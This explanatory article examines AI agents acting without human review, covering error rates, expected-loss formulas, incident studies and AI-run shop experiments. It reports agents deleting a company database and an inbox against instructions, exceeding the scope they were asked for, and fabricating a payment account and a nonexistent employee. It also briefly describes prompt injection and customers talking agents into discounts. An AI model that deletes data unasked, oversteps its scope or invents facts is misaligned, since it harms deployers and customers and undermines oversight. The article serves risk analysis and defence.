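# Deploying AI agents without human review in e-commerce, customer support, trading and vehicles

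## What it means for an agent to act without human review

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools to take actions, such as issuing a refund or placing an order, rather than only writing text. The deployer is the company or person who puts the agent to work and gives it permissions. The agent's authority is the set of actions those permissions allow. An action is unreviewed if it takes effect before a person checks it. The question of whether to allow unreviewed actions arises particularly in buying and selling online (including setting prices), customer support, financial trading and driving.

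Some definitions of "agent" include a lack of supervision. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), by the accountancy body ICAEW, describes agents as software that can carry out complex tasks "without human intervention or oversight". This matches common usage, but a deployer can choose separately whether to use an agent and whether to have a person review its work. Software that prepares refunds and waits for a clerk to approve each one is still an agent. Definitions that combine the two choices make the adoption figures discussed later hard to interpret.

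### One refund request, step by step

In a hypothetical online shop, an agent decides 2,000 refund requests a day. The average refund is $60, and the agent wrongly pays 2% of the requests, or 40 a day. One customer writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for her money back.

1. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call a harness, puts the customer's message, the order record and the shop's refund policy into one long text and passes it to a large language model.
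2. The model answers with a request to use a tool: look up the delivery record for this order. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the text.
3. The model reads the longer text and asks for another tool: refund $60 to the customer's card. The harness sends that instruction to the payment system, using the shop's own credentials.
4. The payment system returns a confirmation. The model reads it, writes to the customer and closes the case. Had the payment failed, the model would have read the error message and tried something else.

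The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into instructions to other systems. The payment system moves money when it receives one of these instructions, which looks exactly like one from a clerk. If the model misreads the delivery record in step 2, the misreading stays in the text and affects every later step.

### How this differs from older automation

Shops and trading firms automated decisions long before language models existed. A pricing rule might match the cheapest competitor but never go below cost plus 10%. A trading algorithm might sell a holding whenever its price drops 5% in a day. Rules like these can lose a lot of money quickly, and a competitor who works out the pricing rule can exploit it by cutting its own price for an afternoon. Still, a programmer chose every input the rule responds to, and nobody can change its output through persuasion.

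A language-model agent is useful because it can interpret open text. No programmer could write a rule for every way a customer might describe a cracked lid. This ability also makes the agent vulnerable, because the refund policy, the order record and the customer's message all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell the shop's instructions from the customer's words. A customer can plead, lie, or write that a supervisor has already approved the refund. Someone who isn't a customer can plant text in a product review or on a web page that the agent will read, so that the agent takes it for an instruction. This is called prompt injection.

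Testing gets harder too. A tester can run the pricing rule on every combination of prices that matters, but can't list every message a customer might send.

Driverless cars meet the definition of an agent, but this contrast doesn't describe them well. Their software uses data from cameras and other sensors, and strangers influence it through their actions on the road rather than through writing.

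### Degrees of oversight

A deployer can divide the work between person and agent in three ways. In the shop they look like this:

- **A person decides.** The agent reads the case and recommends a refund. A clerk reads the case too, makes up her own mind and issues the refund herself.
- **A person approves.** The agent prepares the refund, which then waits at an approval gate, a point where an action stops until a person accepts or rejects it.
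- **The agent decides.** The refund goes out. A person may look at it afterwards, or may not.

Most real systems mix these by type of case. The shop could let its agent decide refunds under $100 and escalate larger ones to a clerk. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, describes a security system of this sort built by Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer. His agents investigate security alerts, gather evidence and discard false alarms, and then decide whether to escalate a case. People handle far fewer alerts, but no one reviews the agents' decisions to drop an alert.

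How much oversight remains depends on whether a person can stop the action in time, as well as on which arrangement the deployer has chosen. If the agent decides every refund alone but the shop's payment system holds refunds until the evening, a clerk who spots a strange batch at noon can still cancel it. She can't if refunds go out immediately. Even someone monitoring the agent may be unable to intervene. ICAEW reports that a coding agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's database in nine seconds while the founder was monitoring it and could do nothing to stop it.

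An approval gate can also fail when it exists only as an instruction to the agent. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an agent to ask for confirmation before acting on her email. According to Goldman, this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. In the real inbox, the agent lost the instruction and started deleting everything, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. ICAEW reports her explanation that the real inbox was too big. Ordinary software that kept the delete function locked until she clicked to approve would have prevented the deletions even after the agent lost the instruction.

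How soon someone notices a failure also matters. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund will complain, probably within the hour, but one who wrongly receives $60 has no reason to write in. The 40 wrong payments a day may go unnoticed until someone reconciles the accounts, and after a month there are 1,200 of them. People notice a car crash immediately but cannot reverse it. So an agent that acts alone may be under better control than one whose every action is reviewed by a tired clerk, if a person can cancel its actions and its errors show up the same day.

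### Why deployers remove the review

Shops let agents act without human review mostly because of the volume of requests. A shop that receives 2,000 requests a day, around the clock, gets one every 43 seconds. If a clerk needs three minutes to check a case properly, reviewing them all takes 100 hours a day, or twelve to thirteen people on eight-hour shifts, some of them at night. The shop would then have to pay for the agent and still staff a whole department. Customers would also wait longer, since an answer that the agent could give in seconds at 3 a.m. would have to wait for a clerk to check it.

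Regulators have largely accepted that people will not review every action an agent takes. In the June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, called relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic". According to HK01's Chinese-language news report *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*, Hong Kong's securities regulator says that a person need not approve every output or action, but that controls should match what the agent has permission to do and how much harm it could cause.

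Some practitioners doubt that the savings are real. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, told Goldman that for most business processes, the work of making agents reliable often outweighs the benefit. Goldman adds that many early users of long-running agents still check logs, review outputs and step in before things go wrong. She cites a post by the investor Nikunj Kothari about a friend who left a party early to get back to his agents. A deployer that saves on clerks' wages may have to pay engineers and monitors instead, and should count both.

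### How far deployment had gone by late 2026

The best figures come from finance. On 26 October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct in the UK, published their fourth survey on AI, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 196 firms responded and the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses, so the results describe those firms and not the whole sector. Of the firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy, as Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports, and most agents recommended actions that people then decided on and carried out. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades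 or initiate payments.

The big trading houses look equally cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to a *Financial Times* report of 13 November cited in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). In Hong Kong, the securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and 78 of their licensed affiliates in July and August. HK01 reports that 30% were using agents in their business and another 25% were piloting them. The uses included some trading-related work, and the amount of human involvement varied.

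Figures from other surveys seem to conflict with these. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) puts the share of financial firms "experimenting with agentic AI" at 52%, based on a worldwide survey published in April. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* cites the same survey but describes the 52% as "already using" it, a stronger claim than Cambridge made. CIO Dive reports that, according to a June report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, 62% of financial firms have deployed agents and 93% of those firms give them autonomy.

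The 93% and 2% figures can probably both be right if "autonomy" in one survey includes an agent filing a document without asking, and "broad autonomy" in the other means something close to running a process alone. A deployer can't learn much from either number without knowing which actions take effect before a person looks at them.

Breeden said in June that consumers and merchants in e-commerce had so far used agents mainly for recommendations. People still executed the transactions, while technology and payment companies worked to automate that step. China may be further along. The Chinese payment company Alipay announced in the first half of 2026 that its AI payment service had passed 120 million transactions in a week. Alipay's own count covers all transactions on the service, including any that a person confirmed.

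Customer support involves both communicating with customers and deciding outcomes for them. Lewis Silkin describes the UK financial firms as willing to use agents for customer communications but reluctant to let them approve outcomes. In the shop example, such a firm would let the agent write the email about the kettle but not send the $60. Public bodies have also started with communication. The city of Kyle, Texas, put an agent from the software company Salesforce on its 311 customer service in March 2025.

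Vehicles have gone furthest in operating without human review because a person has no time to approve a decision in the second before a collision. A driverless car's software must therefore make such decisions itself. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat.

In all four fields, systems are starting to take actions rather than only recommend them. The FCA's *The Mills Review* describes firms making this shift. ICAEW cites a 2026 Deloitte report in which 85% of companies intended to deploy agents but only 21% had mature policies for governing them.

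### Why "can do it" is a long way from "does it reliably"

Reports of AI progress often give the length of task that a model can complete. The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and later models have longer horizons.

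A shop needs an agent that succeeds much more than half the time. Assuming that the chance of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of work gives a rough estimate of how long a task the same model could complete reliably. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of finishing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*), and the longest task that the model completes with reliability *r* is *h* × log₂(1/*r*). With *h* at 320 minutes, that gives about 103 minutes for 80% reliability and less than five minutes for 99%. These are estimates from a simple formula, not METR's measurements, and METR's horizons come largely from software tasks, which differ from refunds. The ratio matters more than the exact lengths. Under this assumption, the 99% task is about 70 times shorter than the 50% task for any model. Breeden put the doubling time of task length at around four months in 2024, but doubling *h* doubles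 both lengths and so leaves their ratio unchanged.

The same pattern appears when tasks are measured in steps instead of minutes. Shyamal Anadkat, formerly an applied AI engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on individual steps "becomes chaotic over a 20-step autonomous workflow". If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance of completing all 20 steps without an error is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. To finish 20 steps correctly 99% of the time, the agent could make only one error in about 2,000 steps. Real agents do somewhat better than this when they read an error message and recover, and somewhat worse when an early mistake makes later ones more likely.

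The hypothetical shop's agent does well by this standard. If a refund takes four steps, an error rate of 2% per refund means the agent gets each step right about 99.5% of the time, but it still pays 40 people a day who should have received nothing.

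## Estimating what an unreviewed error will cost

The shop's 2% error rate is hypothetical, and a deployer with a real agent needs a real figure. The public record of past agent failures is an obvious source, but it is almost useless for estimating how often agents fail, though quite informative about how they fail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from that record by what went wrong between the agent and the people around it.

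### What 695 incidents can tell a deployer

The researchers started from 3,754 records in two public collections of reported AI failures, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched for agent products by name, for the collections' "agentic" tag, and for "agent" or "bot" in the title, and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They read the news reports behind each one and excluded 255. Of these, 135 weren't about an agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and 68 involved harm that didn't arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it. Two of the researchers separately coded a fifth of the remaining incidents and mostly agreed. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.95 for the agent's autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the types of failure.

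They checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of all those eligible. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the omissions affect the counts more than the categories.

There are 12 categories, called failure modes, and one incident can fall under several. In the table, "low autonomy" means a person took part in everything the agent contributed. "High autonomy" means the agent made decisions and acted on them, while people only delegated the task, approved proposals or watched.

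| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | Users don't know they are dealing with an AI, or what role it has | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | Users can't tell where information came from or whether a person checked it | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | Users can't see what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 45 | 36 |
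| Boundary violation | The agent does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | People see the failure but have no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to stop the agent or take over, and fails | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | The people affected can't undo the action or put it right | 22 | 20 |
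| Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent moves away from its role over repeated use | 43 | 13 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission for one purpose stretches to others | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | Users come to rely on the agent for support or judgement | 49 | 5 |

All 12 failure modes occur at both low and high autonomy. Wang and colleagues conclude that more autonomy changes the form a failure takes more often than it changes the kind of failure. Errors that go unnoticed are one example. At low autonomy, the consultancy Deloitte gave an Australian government department an A$440,000 report containing invented references, which an outside academic spotted after publication. At high autonomy, an agent from the software company Lovable wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed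 18,697 user records.

When estimating costs, it helps to distinguish wrong text from wrong actions. Wrong text does damage when someone believes it, and its author can often correct it, whereas a wrong action does damage immediately, sometimes to a stranger. One agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore their place when asked.

The claim that no new kinds of failure appear at high autonomy deserves less weight. About two-thirds of the incidents involve low autonomy, and the authors built their categories from the whole set, so a kind of failure specific to autonomous agents was less likely to get its own category. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so the comparison is partly between old systems and new ones. Finally, the high band combines agents whose users approve a plan in advance with agents whose users see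 only a summary afterwards, and a deployer needs to distinguish between these when deciding whether to add an approval gate. The authors acknowledge all three problems.

### Why the record gives no failure rate

Of the 60 incidents in the table in which people had no time to intervene, 54 involved high autonomy. Autonomy may well make that failure more likely, but the table can't show that it does. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts, and nobody counts the successful attempts, which journalists don't report.

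*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading such numbers can be. Its 487 records include both real failures and weaknesses that security researchers found before anyone was harmed. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, the share with real harm was 8% for agents that needed approval and 54% for fully autonomous ones. This gap is weak evidence for approval gates, because the two groups' records came from different sources. Researchers reporting or demonstrating a weakness, which seldom harms anybody, supplied 23 of the 25 records on approval-gated agents but only 26 of the 59 on fully autonomous agents. When each group in the full registry was given the same mix of sources, the shares became 41% and 45%, which nearly closed the gap. The 41% depends heavily on one or two real incidents, so it doesn't show that approval gates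 are useless. The paper's authors work for a company that sells agent-security products, but they still warn readers against the alarming interpretation.

Incident counts also miss incidents the press never hears about, so *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats them as a reasonable lower bound on most forms of harm. The counts don't bound the rate of harm, because the number of attempts is unknown. Vehicles are the exception among the four fields, because California has records of autonomous miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses those records to turn incident counts into rates. There seems to be no similar public record for refunds.

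Data on costs is also missing. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclosed to the US securities regulator. If a company had disclosed no related risk, the comparison can't show whether the incident cost nothing or the company didn't disclose the cost.

So a deployer has to estimate its own error rate, and it is much better placed to do this than any outside researcher because it knows how many decisions its agent makes. Suppose a clerk at the shop rechecks 500 of the agent's decisions, which takes 25 hours at three minutes each, and finds ten wrong payments. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 3.6%, or 22 to 73 wrong payments a day. That range is wide, but it is far better than anything in a newspaper archive. The clerk must pick the 500 decisions at random, because a sample drawn from complaints would leave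 out the customers who were wrongly paid.

### How errors compound

Some deployers will try to build the estimate by testing single steps and combining the results. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, an agent that gets each step right with probability *p* gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ, as with the 20-step workflow earlier. The chance of getting every step right is about 90% for ten steps at 99% each, but only about 67% for twenty steps at 98% each.

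The same formula gives some grounds for optimism. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) rearranges it to show that a model with per-step accuracy *p* can complete a task of ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps at a chosen success rate *s*. For 90% success, that is about 10 steps at 99% accuracy and 105 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point in per-step accuracy, which would look negligible on a single-step test, therefore lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long.

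Real errors are rarely independent, so the share of tasks completed without an error can be higher or lower than a calculation that assumes independence would give, sometimes by a lot. An agent that completely misunderstands one 20-step task in fifty and does the rest perfectly gets 98% of its steps right and completes 98% of its tasks without an error. Another agent with the same step accuracy, but whose mistakes are spread out so that no task has more than one, completes only 60% without an error. A deployer can't tell from step accuracy alone which of these agents it has.

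When errors cluster, fewer tasks are affected, but those tasks go more badly wrong and their errors are harder to spot. When later steps build on an early mistake, as *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) points out, the result can be consistent and still wrong. If the shop's agent misreads a delivery record, it may pay the refund, apologise for the lost parcel and note on the file that the parcel never arrived. A clerk who checks the payment against the note will find that they match.

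*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* finds that models' per-step accuracy drops as a task goes on. If accuracy is 98% for the first ten steps and 95% for the next ten, the chance of getting all twenty right is 49%, compared with 67% if it stays at 98% throughout.

An agent that catches and repairs half its mistakes in the 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time instead of 67%. Agents may not catch that many. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), models that check their own reasoning without an outside source of truth don't reliably become more accurate and sometimes get worse. In one comparison it cites, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the most accurate of the three models corrected 16.7%. These models are old, and a strong model's remaining errors are presumably the hard ones. At those rates, correction would raise the success rate from 67% to only 74% and 71%, respectively.

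*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team at Villanova University, examines what happens when correction fails. The team had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The typical error occurred about 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the end, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Even when an agent or tool flagged a problem, no response fully removed the error. Agents often changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the trouble.

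Those figures are bleak, but they come only from runs that failed. If an agent had noticed its mistake and fixed it, the run would have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The study therefore can't show how often agents recover, for the same reason that incident collections can't show how often they fail. No one has yet checked the model's annotations against human annotations.

A deployer can avoid most of these problems by measuring whole tasks. The shop would check whether refunds were right and leave the individual steps to the engineers who fix them.

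### From an error rate to an expected loss

An error rate isn't yet a cost. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a formula that connects the two:

**expected loss per decision = P(F) × P(H|F,A) × E[S|H]**

F is a failure, meaning that the agent gets a decision wrong. H is harm, A is the level of automation on a scale from 0 to 1, and S is the size of the loss. P(F) is the failure rate. P(H|F,A), the propagation probability, is the chance that a failure takes effect and does harm at the deployer's chosen level of automation. E[S|H] is the average loss when harm occurs.

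The derivation takes three steps.

1. Expected loss is the average loss with harm times P(H), plus the average loss without harm times the chance of no harm. If there is no loss without harm, only E[S|H] × P(H) remains.
2. P(H) in turn is P(H|F,A) × P(F), plus the chance of harm when the agent was right times the chance that it was right. If harm comes only from failures, only P(H|F,A) × P(F) remains.
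3. Putting the second result into the first gives the formula.

Srivastava and Sah also assume that P(F) doesn't depend on A. The algebra holds without this assumption for any single arrangement, as long as P(F) is the failure rate under that arrangement. The assumption matters when a deployer changes the arrangement and expects the failure rate to stay the same, because the rate may change. A firm that automates heavily may test its agent more thoroughly first, or may give it so many decisions that it meets more unusual cases. Average loss can change too, because an unwatched agent has more time to compound its mistakes before anyone notices.

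The formula's main use is to separate what the model does from what happens to its mistakes. A clerk who reviews refunds has no effect on the model, which goes on getting 2% of requests wrong. She changes how many of those mistakes reach the payment system. Srivastava and Sah prove that if harm requires a wrong decision to take effect, and every wrong decision that takes effect does harm, then the propagation probability is simply the share of wrong decisions that take effect. An approval gate lowers that share by catching some of them. So does holding payments until the evening, if someone uses the time to cancel the bad ones. A hard limit, meaning a cap that ordinary software enforces outside the model, blocks an oversized payment whatever the model has concluded. (A cap on the total paid out also reduces the size of the loss, so it doesn't fit neatly into one term.)

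None of this gives a deployer the actual numbers. In the paper's example of a lender with 1,000 applications a month, human review cuts the monthly loss from $1,275,000 to $225,000. The saving depends on reviewers catching 85% of failures, a rate the paper assumes without measuring.

### Why one disaster can't supply the probability

The paper is weakest where it applies its formula to a real event. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software deployment. Srivastava and Sah put the firm's automation level at 0.9 and its maximum exposure at $500 million. They then solve $440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million and get a P(F) of 98%, which they describe as near-certain failure for each deployment.

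Knight lost $440 million on one day. Expected loss is an average over all deployments, including those that went smoothly, so it can be very different. If 1% of Knight's deployments failed, the paper's other figures would give an expected loss of $4.5 million per deployment, and the loss on that day would have been the same. Finding the real failure rate would require counting Knight's deployments and how many of them failed. It is circular to pick the firm because it failed and then infer that it was very likely to fail.

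The other two inputs don't belong in the equation either. The 0.9 is a score for how automated the firm was, but the formula requires the probability that a failure does harm. The lender example has an automation level of 0.9 and a propagation probability of 0.85. Using 0.85 for Knight gives a failure probability of 104%. The $500 million is an assumed maximum, but the formula requires an average. If the assumed figure were $1 billion, P(F) would be 49%.

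The paper also estimates that better oversight would have cut the loss by 83%. That figure comes only from two assumed numbers, because a fall from 0.9 to 0.15 is 83% whatever happened at Knight. The paper calls the case illustrative and later says that a proper test would need the number of deployments from which the incidents came. That is right, and the same standard rules out the paper's 98% figure. None of this undermines the formula, because its derivation doesn't rely on Knight.

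### What the shop loses

The shop has the counts that were missing from the Knight calculation. Every wrong payment goes out, so the shop's expected loss is 0.02 × 1 × $60, or $1.20 per request. The 40 wrong payments a day cost it $2,400.

If nobody notices for 14 days, the total is $33,600. The cause determines how much the shop could have saved by noticing sooner. If the agent has misread one clause of the returns policy, an engineer who learns of it on the first day can fix it and limit the loss to $2,400. If the 40 payments are unrelated misjudgements, noticing sooner saves little unless the shop can recover the money or build a better agent.

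If clerks review every payment before it goes out and catch 80% of the wrong ones, the propagation probability drops from 1 to 0.2, and the daily loss drops from $2,400 to $480. The shop avoids $1,920 in losses a day, so the 100 hours of daily review save money only if a clerk's time costs less than $19.20 an hour. Neither loss figure includes refunds that the agent wrongly refuses, which need their own error rate and cost.

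A better model is worth most to a deployer that has no review. In the shop example, cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% saves $1,200 a day with no review, but only $240 if clerks already catch 80% of wrong payments. Srivastava and Sah are mistaken to advise shifting money from improving the model to controls when most failures get through. They argue that the return on controls is then higher, but their own formula doesn't imply this. Controls may still be the better purchase if they are cheaper, which seems likely for something like a payment cap.

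### Why the average misleads

These figures describe ordinary days. Suppose that one night a group of fraudsters finds a story the agent accepts and sends in 300 false claims of $400 each. If the agent pays them all, the shop loses $120,000 by morning, as much as it loses to ordinary errors in 50 days.

If this happens once a year, the average daily loss rises from $2,400 to $2,729. The shop loses about $2,400 on each of 364 days and more than $120,000 on the other, and that one day could leave it unable to pay its suppliers. A manager who sees only the average might think the problem had got slightly worse.

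The ordinary error rate can't be used to predict such a night. If the agent's errors were independent, the number of wrong payments would stay between about 28 and 52 on 19 days out of 20, and a day with 300 would essentially never happen. It happens here because the errors are correlated. The same model handles every claim with the same instructions, so a story that gets one false claim paid can get 300 paid. The $60 average can't be used to predict the size of these payments either, because it is based on what ordinary customers paid for their kettles, and fraudsters choose how much to claim.

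Review might not help as much as the earlier calculation suggests. Catching 80% of the false claims would reduce the loss to $24,000, but that rate is for ordinary mistakes, and someone who designs a claim to get past the agent may also design it to get past a clerk. Clerks also can't catch a false claim made at 3 a.m. unless payments are held until they can review them.

The shop could go 100 nights without a fraud like this and still face a serious risk of one. If the chance were 3% every night, the shop would have about a 5% chance of seeing no fraud in 100 nights, so a clean record of that length can't confidently rule out a 3% risk. At $120,000 per fraud, that risk would cost an average of $3,600 a night, more than all the ordinary errors put together, so the shop could still be wrong about which of its two problems costs more.

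The shop also doesn't know how large the rarer problem could get. As described, it has no cap on what its agent can pay out in a night, so other fraudsters could take more than the $120,000 these ones asked for.

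## Agents that set prices, sell and buy

If an agent also sets a shop's prices, fraudsters can take money by asking for a discount before they buy instead of a refund afterwards. The loss then looks like an ordinary sale. Suppose the shop pays $42 for a kettle and sells it for $60. A 25% discount cuts the price to $45 and the profit from $18 to $3. At 80% off, the shop sells the kettle for $12 and loses $30.

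### A shop run by Claude

In spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend* describes the shop as a fridge, some baskets and an iPad where customers paid. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, write to suppliers, chat with customers on Slack and change prices at the checkout. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

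The agent was told to make a profit, but the shop lost money. The steepest loss came from metal cubes. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and other orders followed. The agent quoted prices without doing any research, then bought a large batch of cubes for more than it was charging.

Customers also talked the agent into giving them discount codes, which other customers then used to lower prices the agent had already quoted them. It gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When someone asked why it offered Anthropic employees 25% off if they made up 99% of its customers, the agent called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

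The agent also missed chances to charge more. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru (a Scottish soft drink), which cost $15 online, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, increasing the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95.

The agent also made things up. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah, and later promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. For a shop, the payment error is more serious than the promised delivery. A shop could catch it by checking each day that every order marked as paid has a matching deposit on the bank statement.

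Anthropic's employees started trying to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. An ordinary shop would probably see fewer such attempts, but some of its customers would be trying to take its money rather than amuse themselves.

### What the second phase changed

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the second phase, shows the business doing much better. Few weeks still had a negative profit margin, and the agent was running vending machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

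Anthropic had moved to newer models and given the agent better tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item and collect a customer's money before ordering. Anthropic also required it to follow a procedure of checking the price and delivery time of a new product with its research tools before quoting either. Its prices went up, and the delivery times it promised got longer. Anthropic counts the procedure among the changes that helped most. But Anthropic made several changes over the same period, and customers were also getting tired of asking for discounts, so no one can tell from the results how much of the improvement came from the procedure.

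Adding a second agent as a manager was less successful. Anthropic called it Seymour Cash and made it the CEO, partly to stop the first agent giving things away. Discounts dropped by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash rejected over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic says the business may have started making money despite its CEO. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses.

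Someone who monitored only the discount rate would have seen an 80% improvement. The useful figure is margin per order, which is what the customer paid minus the cost of the goods and any later refund or credit. It would have shown the money lost through refunds and credits.

The agents still needed human supervision when dealing with customers. They were ready to agree on a price for 400 pounds of onions to be bought months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. In response to reported shoplifting, the first agent offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Another employee persuaded it, without evidence, that his whole department had voted for a name for the CEO. The agent ended up announcing that a man called Mihir was the new CEO, and the people running the project had to step in.

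The business made these mistakes under considerable human oversight. The agent had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to approve every purchase. The sums were also small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports total sales of just over $14,000 across its network of seven vending machines.

### Customers who bargain

Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them too willing to give customers discounts. Better prompts reduced the problem, but people still found other ways to get a bargain. When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test both versions of the system, they also found ways to get things for free.

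Ordinary shops have the same problem. In early 2026, a British shop's chatbot reportedly offered a customer 80% off. It isn't clear whether a shop has to honour such an offer. Under English law, a buyer can't hold a seller to a price that the buyer knew was a mistake, and a customer who spent an evening pressing a chatbot for a discount may well know that it was. But a court might treat the chatbot's offer as the shop's own, because the shop chose to let it talk to customers. The shop is in a better position if it hasn't yet accepted the order, so it helps if the checkout holds any order with an unusual discount.

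A discount code can cost far more than one bad sale because people share it. If 100 people buy a kettle with the 80% code, the shop loses $3,000 and would have to sell 167 kettles at full price to earn it back. A code that works only once limits the loss to $30.

The discount rate would show this quickly, particularly if the shop looks at the largest discounts as well as the average. If the shop sells 500 kettles at full price in a day and ten at 80% off, the average discount is about 1.6%, but a list of orders sold below cost would show all ten, each with the same code. The shop should also check whether longer conversations tend to end in larger discounts, which would mean that the agent is rewarding customers for persistence.

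### Misreading stock and demand

An agent can also lose money without anyone trying to trick it. A drinks maker's system reportedly produced too many cans because it didn't recognise the holiday labels on them. Such an error could repeat. If the software counted only the cans it recognised, it would register a warehouse full of holiday cans as empty and order another production run. The new cans would carry the same labels, so the software would keep ordering more.

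In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a San Francisco shop called Andon Market and put an AI agent named Luna in charge. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna got a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and instructions to turn a profit. It chose the products, set the prices and hired staff, though Andon Labs formally employed them. Luna's best-known mistake is in the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The Ukrainian site bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarises Bloomberg's report, adds that Luna scheduled too few workers for the weekend rush and that the shop had lost about $13,000.

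Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. The rent is $7,500 a month, or $250 a day, so $500 in sales would leave only $250 for stock, wages and other costs. The estimate makes more sense if the $500 is gross profit, meaning sales minus the cost of the goods. A deployer should check whether an agent's figure refers to sales or gross profit before relying on it.

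At a café that Andon Labs started in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Andon Labs says that Mona suggested using the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. To deal with fresh tomatoes spoiling, Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The staff put its stranger purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

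Unlike the agent, the staff knew about the stove. Café workers learn such things without anyone writing them down, but an agent has only the information it receives as text, and it can lose that too. News Anyway reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and later lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. In July another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged "no issue".

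Thinking for longer may make an agent more forgetful. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ran a simulated vending machine and often left it mostly empty. It did better when its reasoning effort was set below the maximum. At the maximum, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens (pieces of the text a model writes to work through a problem), so it had to compress its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs hypothesizes that the model lost useful information each time.

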